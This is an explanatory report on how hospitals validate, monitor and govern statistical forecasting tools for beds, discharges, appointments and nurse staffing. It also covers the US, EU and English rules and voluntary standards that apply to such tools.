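# Clinical oversight, local validation and revalidation of prediction tools in hospital operations

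## What the tools predict and how their errors are measured

Clinical oversight, local validation and revalidation are safeguards for the statistical and machine-learning models that hospitals use to plan their work. Clinical oversight means that named people approve a model, monitor its performance and can overrule it. Local validation tests a model on data from the hospital that will use it, before anyone acts on its output. Revalidation repeats that test on newer data, on a schedule or after a warning sign. These operations tools guide decisions about beds, patient flow, appointments or staffing rather than diagnosis or treatment.

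Hospitals made such forecasts long before they had machine learning. The usual method for emergency admissions is a rolling average for each day of the week, according to King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*. An average of the last six Tuesdays doesn't reflect which patients are in the emergency department this Tuesday. Electronic health records hold that information, almost minute by minute, and most newer tools are designed to use it.

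### Who acts on each forecast, and what a mistake costs

Bed managers are the main users of admission forecasts. The tool estimates the probability that each patient in the emergency department will need an inpatient bed, and bed managers use the total to decide which wards to clear and whether planned operations can go ahead. When the forecast is too low, patients wait in the emergency department for a ward bed (known as boarding) or end up on a ward for another specialty. King and colleagues link these failures to longer stays, more medical errors and, for older patients, worse long-term outcomes. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* cites research that links crowding to deaths. The harm is harder to see when the forecast is too high. Beds stay empty, and the hospital may cancel an operation it had room for.

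The supply of beds depends on discharges. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) predicted discharges over the next 24 hours at four Oxfordshire hospitals with about 1,100 beds between them. Ward staff can use a prediction for one patient to book transport home, prepare medicines and arrange cleaning, while bed managers need the total number of discharges. The total can also inform larger decisions, such as sending less complex patients to a neighbouring hospital, which Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) envisage in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*. If the predicted discharges do not happen, the hospital has promised beds it does not have, and ward doctors come under pressure to send patients home.

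Wei and colleagues counted deaths and transfers as discharges. This makes sense for counting beds, since each one frees a bed, but it means that a high probability of discharge does not show that a patient is well enough to leave, so a clinician has to check. *Improving patient flow during infectious disease outbreaks using machine learning* proposes that bed managers run the model and that a medical professional screen the patients at the top of the list before anyone makes arrangements.

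Length-of-stay models extend the same task to several days ahead. They provide estimates that clinicians seldom write down themselves. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* found clinician predictions recorded in only 3.4% of elective admissions and 4.8% of emergency ones.

Outpatient clinics use tools that estimate the probability that a patient will miss a booked appointment. When the probability is high, schedulers can call to remind the patient or book a second patient into the same slot. If the tool wrongly predicts an absence, a reminder call wastes a few minutes, but a double booking leaves two patients waiting for one doctor. If it fails to predict an absence, the slot goes unused while other patients wait for an appointment.

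Nurse managers use staffing forecasts to decide whether to change a roster, move a nurse from another ward or call on the float pool, a group of nurses without a fixed ward. An underestimate leaves a ward short, and an overestimate may lead managers to take nurses from another ward for a need that never arises. Even a correct head count can mislead, because, as Varghese (2026) points out in *The CARE Framework*, a nurse trained for one intensive care unit may not be ready to work safely in another without orientation. Varghese also relates that Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, reported 95% accuracy in predicting staffing needs. That figure is hard to use without knowing what counts as accurate, because coming within one nurse on each shift is very different from coming within 5% of a month's hours.

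### From patient probabilities to a bed count

At four in the afternoon, a model might estimate the probability that each of 20 patients in an emergency department will need a bed.

| Patients | Probability for each | Expected admissions | Variance | Expected admissions if every probability rises by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
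| **20** | | **7.0** | **2.9** | **8.0** |

The forecast is seven beds, the sum of the probabilities, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which seven patients. For a patient with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the 20 outcomes are independent, the variances add up to 2.9, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.7 beds.

The spread matters as much as the total. If the probabilities are right, a bed manager who clears seven beds will run short on about 38% of such afternoons. Clearing nine would reduce that to about 7%. The right number depends on how else the hospital could use the two extra beds, which is a judgement for people who know the surgical list. They can make that judgement only if the dashboard shows a range and not just "7".

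This calculation assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, which is often too optimistic. A virus in a care home can send in several patients who all need beds, and a cautious doctor on shift may admit more patients of every kind. When outcomes are correlated like this, the true spread is wider than 1.7.

A working forecast also needs a time limit and an allowance for people who have not arrived yet. King and colleagues, whose forecast is used at University College London Hospitals, estimate each patient's chance of moving to a ward within the next four or eight hours, then add a count for later arrivals. Suppose each of the 20 patients, if they need a bed, has an even chance of moving within four hours. The forecast for that period falls from seven beds to 3.5, and adding two expected admissions among people who have not arrived yet brings it to 5.5.

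For the later arrivals, King and colleagues use a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, found that the variance of daily arrivals at Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia was 1.6 to 6.7 times the mean, depending on the quarter. For daily admissions, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.64. A Poisson model would therefore badly understate how much daily arrivals vary there, but would affect a forecast of admissions less.

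### A good ranking with the wrong total

If an error in the model adds 0.05 to every probability, the patients stay in the same order, but the forecast rises from seven beds to eight.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks the cases that had the outcome above those that did not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who needed a bed had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. If four, two and one of the 20 patients are admitted from the three groups, as the original probabilities imply, the AUROC is 0.83. After the change it is still 0.83, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

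Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Over many afternoons, the hospital admits 80% of the patients in the top group, but the altered model predicts an 85% chance of admission for them. It predicts 15% for the bottom group, of whom 10% are admitted. These errors directly affect bed managers, who add up the probabilities to estimate how many patients will need beds.

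Bed error is the difference between the number of beds predicted and the number needed over a stated period. Two common ways of averaging it can give quite different results. Williams and colleagues illustrate their measure with a model that predicts 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 beds too few on three days and 3.0 too many on the fourth. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, is 3.0 beds a day. If the signs are kept, the errors partly cancel and the average is 1.5 beds too few. This signed average shows whether the model tends to predict too many beds or too few.

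A hospital needs both the average absolute error and the average signed error. Even a perfectly calibrated model will miss by chance, and for the 20 patients its average absolute error is about 1.3 beds. Adding 0.05 to every probability raises that only to about 1.6 beds, which is easy to overlook, but it moves the average signed error from zero to one bed.

Published errors can be checked against this floor of unavoidable error. The Perth department saw about 187 children a day, and the model's Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.113. On these figures, chance alone would produce an average unsigned miss of nearly four beds a day if admissions are independent. The published bed error for the version that the team retrained every week is only 2.57, probably because the misses within each week partly cancelled before the averaging. *Simulation of covariate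 and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, covers a general hospital elsewhere in Perth with about 200 emergency visits a day. It reports a quarterly bed error as low as 0.47, which is almost certainly a signed average. A hospital that compares its own unsigned daily error with either figure may think its tool is worse than it is.

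The changes over time are more informative than the levels, and they follow the same pattern as the 20 patients. In the children's hospital simulation, the AUROC of a model that the team never retrained fell modestly, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day through its emergency department. At the general hospital, a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data ranked patients slightly better in the following six years than it had in training, with a mean AUROC of 0.875 against 0.860. Its daily bed error averaged 7.42 over those years, a problem that a buyer who saw only the AUROC would have missed.

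### Two kinds of drift

Some of that decline comes from changes in the patients and some from changes in the hospital. Covariate drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, such as patients' ages or recorded complaints. Suppose winter brings frailer people to the department, so that eight of the 20 have a probability of 0.8, five have 0.4 and seven have 0.1. The forecast rises to 9.1 beds. If those probabilities still hold, the forecast is correct despite the drift. Drift can cause errors when the new patients are unlike anyone in the training data, because the model then has little basis for its predictions.

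Concept drift is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose the hospital opens a same-day treatment unit that prevents half of the middle group's admissions. The model still gives each of those five patients a 0.4 probability of admission, but the true probability is now 0.2. The forecast stays at seven beds when the hospital needs six. Checking the inputs alone would not reveal the error, because they have not changed. University College London Hospitals experienced a similar change when it introduced same-day emergency care late in 2020, and King and colleagues retrained their models on data from about that time onward.

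The term "concept drift" has more than one meaning. Williams and colleagues use it in both of their studies for a loss of performance from any cause, but it can also mean a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Anyone reading a vendor's promise to detect concept drift should ask which of the two the software looks for. Detecting either requires outcome data, but performance can fall even when the relationship has not changed.

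### Inputs that describe the hospital

Many of the strongest predictors are operational inputs, meaning data about how the hospital delivers care, such as which tests staff ordered, how often they took a patient's blood pressure, or how full the wards are. These are informative because staff act on what they see. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that the hour of a laboratory order sometimes predicts death better than the result does. Staff collect routine samples in the early morning, so an order at an unusual hour is often a sign that someone is worried.

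Leaving out such inputs can worsen a model's performance. Wei and colleagues cite a discharge model from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that used data on staff activity in the electronic record, including how often staff viewed, updated or printed notes. Its AUROC was 0.92 with those data and 0.86 without them.

However, these habits are specific to one hospital. *Prediction across healthcare settings* (Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) describes a site where an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission because staff ordered the test as part of a routine set for sicker patients. The calcium level itself had little to do with it. At another site, a height measurement was a useful predictor because staff measured height almost exclusively in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. If the calcium model were moved to a hospital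 that tests everybody's calcium, all 20 patients in the example would have the test order that the model associates with serious illness, and the forecast would rise for no medical reason.

Barak-Corren and colleagues measured the effect of moving models between hospitals at two children's hospitals and a community hospital in the United States, which admitted between 7.9% and 26.9% of their emergency patients. Models trained at the hospital that used them had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for models transferred unchanged from another hospital. The highest AUROC for a transferred model came from using the Boston children's hospital's model at the Los Angeles children's hospital. Using the Los Angeles model in Boston gave the lowest, so having similar patients is at most some reassurance that a model will work at another hospital.

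The same thing can happen to a model that stays at one hospital. If the hospital adds calcium to its standard blood panel, more patients have the test (covariate drift), and having had it no longer distinguishes the sicker patients (concept drift). Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue along these lines in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patient populations and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, they argue, so one favourable test cannot settle whether a model works. The argument is stronger for operations tools, because an administrator can change an important input by issuing a memo. Operational inputs contribute enough that removing them all would be an overreaction, but somebody has to know which ones the model uses and be told when the practices behind them change.

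### A bed-allocation trial and a command centre

Kettering General Hospital in England tried to go beyond forecasting and have software suggest a bed for each patient. NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes the project, which the hospital ran for 14 weeks with an NHS innovation team and the company Faculty. They used five years of pseudonymised admission records to build a virtual hospital, and used a statistical model to forecast how many patients with given characteristics would arrive.

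For the suggestions, the team compared a "greedy" method, which picks the best bed available at the moment of admission, with a search that first considers who is likely to arrive in the next couple of hours. The search needed a great deal of computing power. The greedy method needed less and was easier to explain, so the team put it in the staff interface. Staff could see the forecast on the screen, but the suggestions did not account for expected arrivals.

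The obstacles at Kettering were mostly ordinary. The hospital had no central source of patient-flow data, and staff would have needed an easy way to update the software when a ward layout changed or beds were added. One member of the bed management team objected to the saying that "a bed is a bed". The objection also applies to bed error, because a forecast can get the total right even when every free bed is on the wrong ward. The project produced a proof of concept but did not demonstrate the shorter stays and fewer patient moves that NHS England lists among its potential benefits.

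A hospital command centre is a large central hub that combines several forecasts with live data on beds, staff, surgery and transport, and assigns people to act on them. Varghese reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore assigned emergency patients to beds 38% faster with a command centre. The centre also brought bed-placement nurses, transport staff and admitting staff together, which might well have sped up bed assignment even without predictions. Varghese warns against treating such results as proof of cause, and adds that the "AI" in a command centre may be only simple rules or older coordination technology.

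GE HealthCare, which sells command-centre software, launched CareIntellect for Operations on 15 September 2026. According to the vendor, as reported in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026), one model forecasts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead from inputs that include staffing and transfer requests, and another predicts each patient's discharge day and updates the prediction every hour. The software also recommends actions to charge nurses and unit managers, so an error in the discharge model can lead to a recommendation to hurry a patient's discharge.

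The first two customers are Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems in Honolulu. GE HealthCare (2025) had announced a year earlier that both would help develop the software. Good results at either would be encouraging, but they would come from hospitals that helped develop it, and another hospital would still need to measure the bed error on its own wards.

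## Which laws and standards apply

No federal rule in the United States requires a hospital to measure a bed forecast's error on its own wards before acting on it. European and English rules come closer to requiring this for some tools. Which rules apply depends mostly on what the software is for and who uses its output, and hardly at all on the kind of model it uses.

Three example tools illustrate which laws and standards apply. A bed-demand forecast gives bed managers a total, such as seven beds needed by 8 p.m. A discharge ranker lists inpatients by their probability of leaving within 24 hours, and staff work down the list. A nurse scheduler predicts how many nurses each ward will need and assigns named nurses to shifts.

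### Medical device law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed that definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes any software function intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the statute's examples, which include appointment schedules, business analytics, admissions, and practice and inventory management.

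The bed forecast fits easily, because it concerns admissions and adds up probabilities to plan ward space. The list doesn't mention staffing or rosters, but it opens with "including", so its items are examples, and nurse scheduling looks a lot like practice management. A nurse scheduler would also probably not meet the basic definition of a device, because it isn't intended to diagnose or treat anyone. Developers who are unsure can work through the FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Administrative Support*, a set of online questions that leads to the answer "likely not a device" for this kind of software.

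The discharge ranker is harder to place because the answer turns on what its developer intends. If the developer presents the list as a way to count beds and book transport, it is administrative support. If the developer presents the patients at the top as medically ready to leave, the software is giving advice about their care, and it has to qualify under a different exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E), which covers some clinical decision support. (A developer could argue that going home is not "treatment", but ending a patient's hospital treatment is close enough that a hospital shouldn't rely on the argument.)

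That exclusion has conditions, and a ranker could fail any of them:

- The software may not analyse medical images or signals. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) explains that, under FDA guidance from January 2026, continuous or streaming measurements generally count as a signal pattern, while separate, intermittent readings count as ordinary medical information. A ranker that uses blood pressures taken every four hours could therefore qualify, but one fed by a bedside monitor probably could not.
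- The advice must go to a health care professional. The FDA defines this as someone whom a state licenses, registers or certifies to administer health care, which includes registered nurses. A bed manager with a nursing licence counts, and one with a purely administrative background does not.
- The professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. A bare list of names and percentages gives a doctor nothing to review.

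No developer could defensibly sell a model that counts deaths as discharges, like the Oxfordshire one, as a test of readiness to go home.

The law applies to each function of a product separately. A command centre can contain a bed forecast that the FDA does not regulate and a patient-monitoring feature that it does. Bass, Berry & Sims warn that a developer can unintentionally turn software into a device by releasing an update that adds a feature to analyse data or predict risk. A hospital would do well to ask the vendor in writing which functions it treats as devices, and to ask again after each major update.

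The FDA notes that even administrative software can lose its exclusion if the agency finds that a function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and meets certain further criteria, or if the software meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device. Both cases are exceptional, so a hospital shouldn't expect the FDA to routinely scrutinize a bed forecast under either.

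Failures of software outside device law also go mostly unrecorded. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) acknowledges that nobody has a duty to report adverse events from such software. For the two years to July 2024, the agency had one report about administrative software. A radiology system had failed to send an examination to the scheduling queue because the user opened a second examination before saving notes on the first. The reporter described a possible delay but no harm to a patient.

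The FDA concluded that non-device software brought more benefits than risks, but this is weak reassurance about bed forecasts. The agency included studies regardless of their quality, and its evidence on administrative software came from tools as different as a pharmacy stock system and a mobile app for mothers with substance use disorder. In July 2026 it asked for comments to inform its next report, on topics that included staff training, change management and overreliance on software.

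### The rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all American hospitals. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The National Law Review traces the regulation to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government learned of possible bias in states' crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing treatment when hospitals are overwhelmed.

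Under the regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a hospital must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics. For each tool it identifies, it must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025.

The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), part of the government's online edition of the regulations, defines such a tool as any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses "to support clinical decision-making". A discharge ranker meets this definition when doctors or nurses use it to choose whom to assess for discharge. Age is an obvious input for such a model, so the duties will usually apply. This is so even if the developer has successfully argued that the software is not a medical device, because that is a separate legal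 test and a hospital has to apply both.

A bed total does not support a clinical decision in this sense. The preamble to the 2024 rule also lists patient scheduling and "employment and staffing-related activities" as uses outside section 92.210. The duty to search for risky inputs therefore does not apply to the bed forecast, the nurse scheduler or a tool that predicts missed appointments. But the same forecasting model would come under the section if the hospital showed its individual admission probabilities on emergency doctors' screens and the doctors used them to decide whom to admit, because it would then be supporting clinical decisions.

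The general ban on discrimination still applies when a tool falls outside section 92.210, because the eCFR text defines a health programme to include "all of the operations" of a hospital. A clinic that double-books Black patients more often than white patients because of a model's predictions may therefore be breaking the law, but it has no specific duty to look for the problem beforehand. This is a strange gap, because the clinic is unlikely to notice such a pattern unless it looks.

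The same regulations do not cover an employer's employment practices, so nurses affected by the scheduler have to rely on employment law, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Staffing law also applies to the finished roster, whatever software produced it. Medicare's conditions for hospitals, at 42 CFR 482.23, require adequate numbers of nurses, and California sets minimum ratios, such as one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. A hospital cannot use a forecast of a quiet night to justify a roster below the minimum. These rules protect patients from the worst outcome of a bad forecast, but they do not require anyone to check whether the forecasts are accurate.

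### What remains of the federal transparency rule

Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health record software to give hospitals a "model card" for each predictive tool the software offers. The card's 31 pieces of information include who built the tool and who paid for it, the data behind it, how the developer tested it, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label in a letter about the plan to abolish them.

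The requirement for model cards ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule usually called HTI-5. ONC first proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed 14 and revised seven. It still removed the model cards, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

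Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons. The office found that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule.

The point about clinicians is probably right, but it leaves out the people who needed the information. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were hospital purchasing, safety and governance staff. The argument about other regulators is even weaker for operations tools, because the office is relying on FDA regulation and section 92.210, and neither covers a bed forecast.

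The loss is limited because the cards only ever covered predictive tools that came with certified record software. A hospital that built its own forecast or bought a separate command centre had no right to a card. A hospital that has a card should save a copy before 28 December. After that, it can get the same information only by asking. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update.

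This also affects the discharge ranker. According to the preamble to the anti-discrimination rule, when the government judges whether a hospital's efforts were "reasonable", it may consider whether the developer had given the hospital information about possible discrimination. A hospital that never asks for this information will have less to go on when it looks for bias, and its resulting ignorance would be a weak defense.

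### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and two of its entries are relevant to hospital operations. The entry on emergency services includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The entry on employment covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers.

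A bed forecast is unlikely to be high-risk. It uses data on patients in the emergency department, but it predicts a total and does not rank them. If staff start using the probabilities for individual patients to decide who gets the next bed, the tool begins to resemble triage. A forecast based on a rolling average for each day of the week is probably not an "AI system", because the European Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude such simple predictions.

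The discharge ranker does not clearly fit the triage entry, since its patients have already left the emergency department, but it could be high-risk on other grounds. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. European device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or therapy. As in the United States, the ranker's status therefore depends largely on whether the developer offers the list as a bed count or as advice about the patient.

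The nurse scheduler forecasts staffing needs and assigns shifts, and these two functions have to be considered separately. Forecasting that a ward will need six nurses on Tuesday night does not concern any individual and is not high-risk. Assigning named nurses to shifts may be. There is a reasonable case that a scheduler that matches qualifications and stated availability falls outside the entry, although a broad reading of "terms" of work could include shift patterns. A scheduler that gives nurses unpopular shifts because of their past sickness or speed of work is plainly within it.

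Article 6 allows a developer to argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which includes predicting their reliability or performance at work. A scheduling tool that estimates which nurses are likely to call in sick is therefore high-risk if its use falls within the employment entry.

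A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and Article 26 requires it to follow the developer's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk. The hospital must also make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives, so nurses would learn about the scheduler before it assigned their shifts. For uses listed in Annex III, Article 27 also requires public hospitals, and private hospitals that provide public services, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use.

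The developer has to test the system and state its accuracy in the instructions, and the hospital has to monitor the system and look after its inputs. Article 26 does not expressly require the hospital to validate the system locally by comparing predictions with outcomes on its own wards before anyone acts on them. Admission models can perform badly after moving between hospitals, so the stated accuracy may not apply to the hospital's own patients.

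In the 2024 text, the duties for Annex III systems applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should rely on the dates in the current consolidated text of Article 113. Until it has confirmed a later date, it is prudent to act as if the Annex III duties already apply. Postponement would not change which of the three tools the duties cover.

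### Clinical safety in England

In England, DCB0160 is a mandatory NHS standard for managing clinical risk when health organisations deploy and use health IT. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device.

Under DCB0160, the hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The hospital writes a risk management plan and keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient, and how severe and likely the harm is. It then decides on controls and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety case report sets out the argument that the system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer's safety case is a starting point, but it cannot cover hazards that come from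 the hospital's wards, staff and data.

For the bed forecast, one hazard might be that the total is too low and patients wait overnight in the emergency department. One possible cause is a broken data feed that leaves out the last hour's arrivals. The hospital could control this with an on-screen warning when data are out of date and an instruction to go back to the rolling average. Another possible cause is a change in practice, such as opening a same-day treatment unit. The control might be a rule that nobody opens such a unit without telling the person in charge of the model.

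After the software goes live, the hospital has to keep the log up to date, review the safety case when it modifies the system, and manage the risks of eventually switching the system off. Retraining a model modifies the system, so the hospital should at least look at the safety case each time.

DCB0160 almost certainly applies to the discharge ranker, which can affect a patient's care that same day. It probably applies to the bed forecast too, because the forecast influences where patients go, though a vendor might describe it as a management report. It is less clear whether the standard applies to the nurse scheduler, since an ordinary rostering system is closer to personnel software than to health IT. But if it also produces instructions to move nurses between wards during a shift, a cautious hospital would apply the standard to it.

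DCB0160's main weakness for this purpose is that it sets no statistical test. It specifies no minimum AUROC or maximum error for bed forecasts, and it does not require a period in silent mode. A hospital could write a complete safety case for a badly calibrated model if nobody thought to list miscalibration as a hazard. Still, of all the rules here, it is the most likely to make a hospital write down how a wrong bed forecast could hurt someone.

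### Voluntary guidance and certification

In the United States, private bodies address some of what federal law does not cover. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and industry, issued joint guidance on AI in health care generally. Its seven elements include a governance structure, data security, staff training and patient privacy.

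The elements on risk and monitoring are the most relevant here. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, summarises them as recommending that a hospital obtain validation and bias data from the vendor, test the tool on local data, keep testing and monitoring it after deployment, and report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body. For operations tools, this reporting would partly make up for the lack of adverse event reports required by the FDA.

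Under the guidance, the amount of monitoring should depend on how close a tool is to patient care. This is sensible in general, but it could lead a hospital to give bed forecasts the lowest priority because they aren't used to treat patients, even though a wrong forecast can leave a dozen patients waiting in corridors. A hospital that follows the guidance should judge closeness by what happens when the forecast is wrong rather than by who uses it.

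Another provision advises telling patients when AI directly affects their care, "when appropriate". Palmieri and colleagues object that the difficult questions all lie in deciding what words like "appropriate" mean. Few people would expect to be told that AI was used to predict a bed total, but a patient ranked first for discharge by such a tool might reasonably want to know.

The guidance is not part of the Joint Commission's accreditation requirements, which hospitals must meet to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues think it could still matter in court, because judges may consult guidance from reputable organisations when they decide what reasonable care required. That could help a doctor who argues that checking the software was the hospital's job. It also leaves a small hospital exposed to liability if it cannot afford the checks, although courts may take its resources into account.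 Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Research that Palmieri and colleagues cite found that 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested their models' accuracy locally, and 44% had used their own data to look for bias.

Some question whether thousands of hospitals should each validate their own prediction tools. Hospitals do not assess every doctor's competence from scratch, because state licensing bodies have already done much of that work. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has proposed a network of private laboratories to evaluate algorithms in a similar way. The Trump administration opposes the idea, amid concern that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. Central evaluation would also be less complete for operations tools than licensing is for doctors. A central laboratory could check a vendor's code, documentation and general performance,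 which would save small hospitals a lot of effort, but it could not detect local practices, such as a hospital ordering a calcium test for every patient.

CHAI followed the guidance with playbooks in 2026. More than 100 health care organisations contributed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks cover eight subjects, including written policy, risk and impact assessments, data management, outside suppliers, and managing a tool throughout its life. They describe baseline controls for each hospital to adapt, so they are more useful for deciding what paperwork and procedures should exist than how large an error in a bed forecast is tolerable.

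In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI for hospitals and health systems. It covers five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training. According to Healthcare Innovation, it certifies organisations and does not validate or certify individual AI products. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has procedures for checking its tools, but not that a particular tool, such as this winter's bed forecast, has passed those checks. A vendor whose customers are certified cannot present their certification as approval of its software.

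### The three tools against the rules

The table's entries apply to tools that do only what their descriptions say. "Own checks only" means that no specific rule requires anyone to test whether the tool works at the hospital that uses it.

| Rule or standard | Bed-demand forecast | Discharge ranker | Nurse scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, section 520(o) | Outside | Outside if it only helps to count beds; if it advises on patients' readiness, outside only if it meets the decision support conditions | Outside |
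| US anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Outside, but the general ban on discrimination applies | Applies when clinicians use it to choose patients | Outside; employment law applies |
| US model cards | End on 28 December 2026 | End on 28 December 2026 | End on 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk if it assigns work by behaviour or traits; a head-count forecast is not |
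| England, DCB0160 | Probably applies | Applies | Doubtful for ordinary rostering |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Local accuracy testing in the US | **Own checks only** | **Own checks only**, unless it is a regulated device | **Own checks only**; staffing law still governs the roster |
| Local accuracy testing in the EU | **Own checks only** | **Own checks only** before use; monitoring duties if high-risk | **Own checks only** before use; monitoring duties if high-risk |
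| Local accuracy testing in England | **Own checks only**, unless the safety case calls for a test | **Own checks only**, unless the safety case calls for a test | **Own checks only** |

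## Deciding who in the hospital is responsible

Where no law requires a hospital to test a forecast, the test happens only if someone there is responsible for it. There is plenty of advice on how to assign that responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, covers 19 frameworks, 16 of which emphasise maintenance and monitoring. But according to a study summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *From principles to practice* (2026), earlier frameworks mostly stay at the level of ethical principles, which hospitals struggle to turn into procedures, so an account of a working committee is more useful to them.

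### From request to retirement at UW Health

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, set up a separate working group for each of its first prediction tools, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). The groups knew their subjects and moved quickly, but nobody had an overview of the tools or held them all to one standard. The health system therefore placed the groups under a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee, whose members come from medicine, data science, IT, hospital operations, ethics and law.

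The committee oversees predictive tools that affect clinical care, including those used for length-of-stay predictions and inpatient capacity management. It does not oversee models that predict whether a patient will pay a bill. This boundary is sensible, because a hospital could easily class its bed forecast with its billing software and never review it again.

The person who wants a tool answers the basic questions on an intake form and brings the case to the committee, which decides whether the use is worth pursuing. If it is, the committee appoints a sub-committee for that tool. The sub-committee tests the model on UW Health's own data, has clinicians check that the model predicts the right outcome, and completes the rest of the form. No tool gets approval until the form is complete. The committee answers to the health system's clinical and informatics leaders, who control the resources.

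After launch, the same sub-committee continues to check the tool's performance at intervals suited to that tool. It may recommend an update, a replacement or retirement. One retired tool predicted unusually busy days at an emergency department, and managers used it to decide whether to call in an extra doctor. As ordinary days grew busier, the hospital raised its daily staffing until it no longer needed the call-in shift. Checking accuracy alone would not have shown that the tool was no longer needed, because its predictions could still have been correct.

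By 2022 the process had led to ten deployments, two retirements and one rejection before use. Both retired tools were still performing as intended, so neither case shows that the committee would catch a failing tool. Liao and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they offer the replacements and retirements as proof that their monitoring works.

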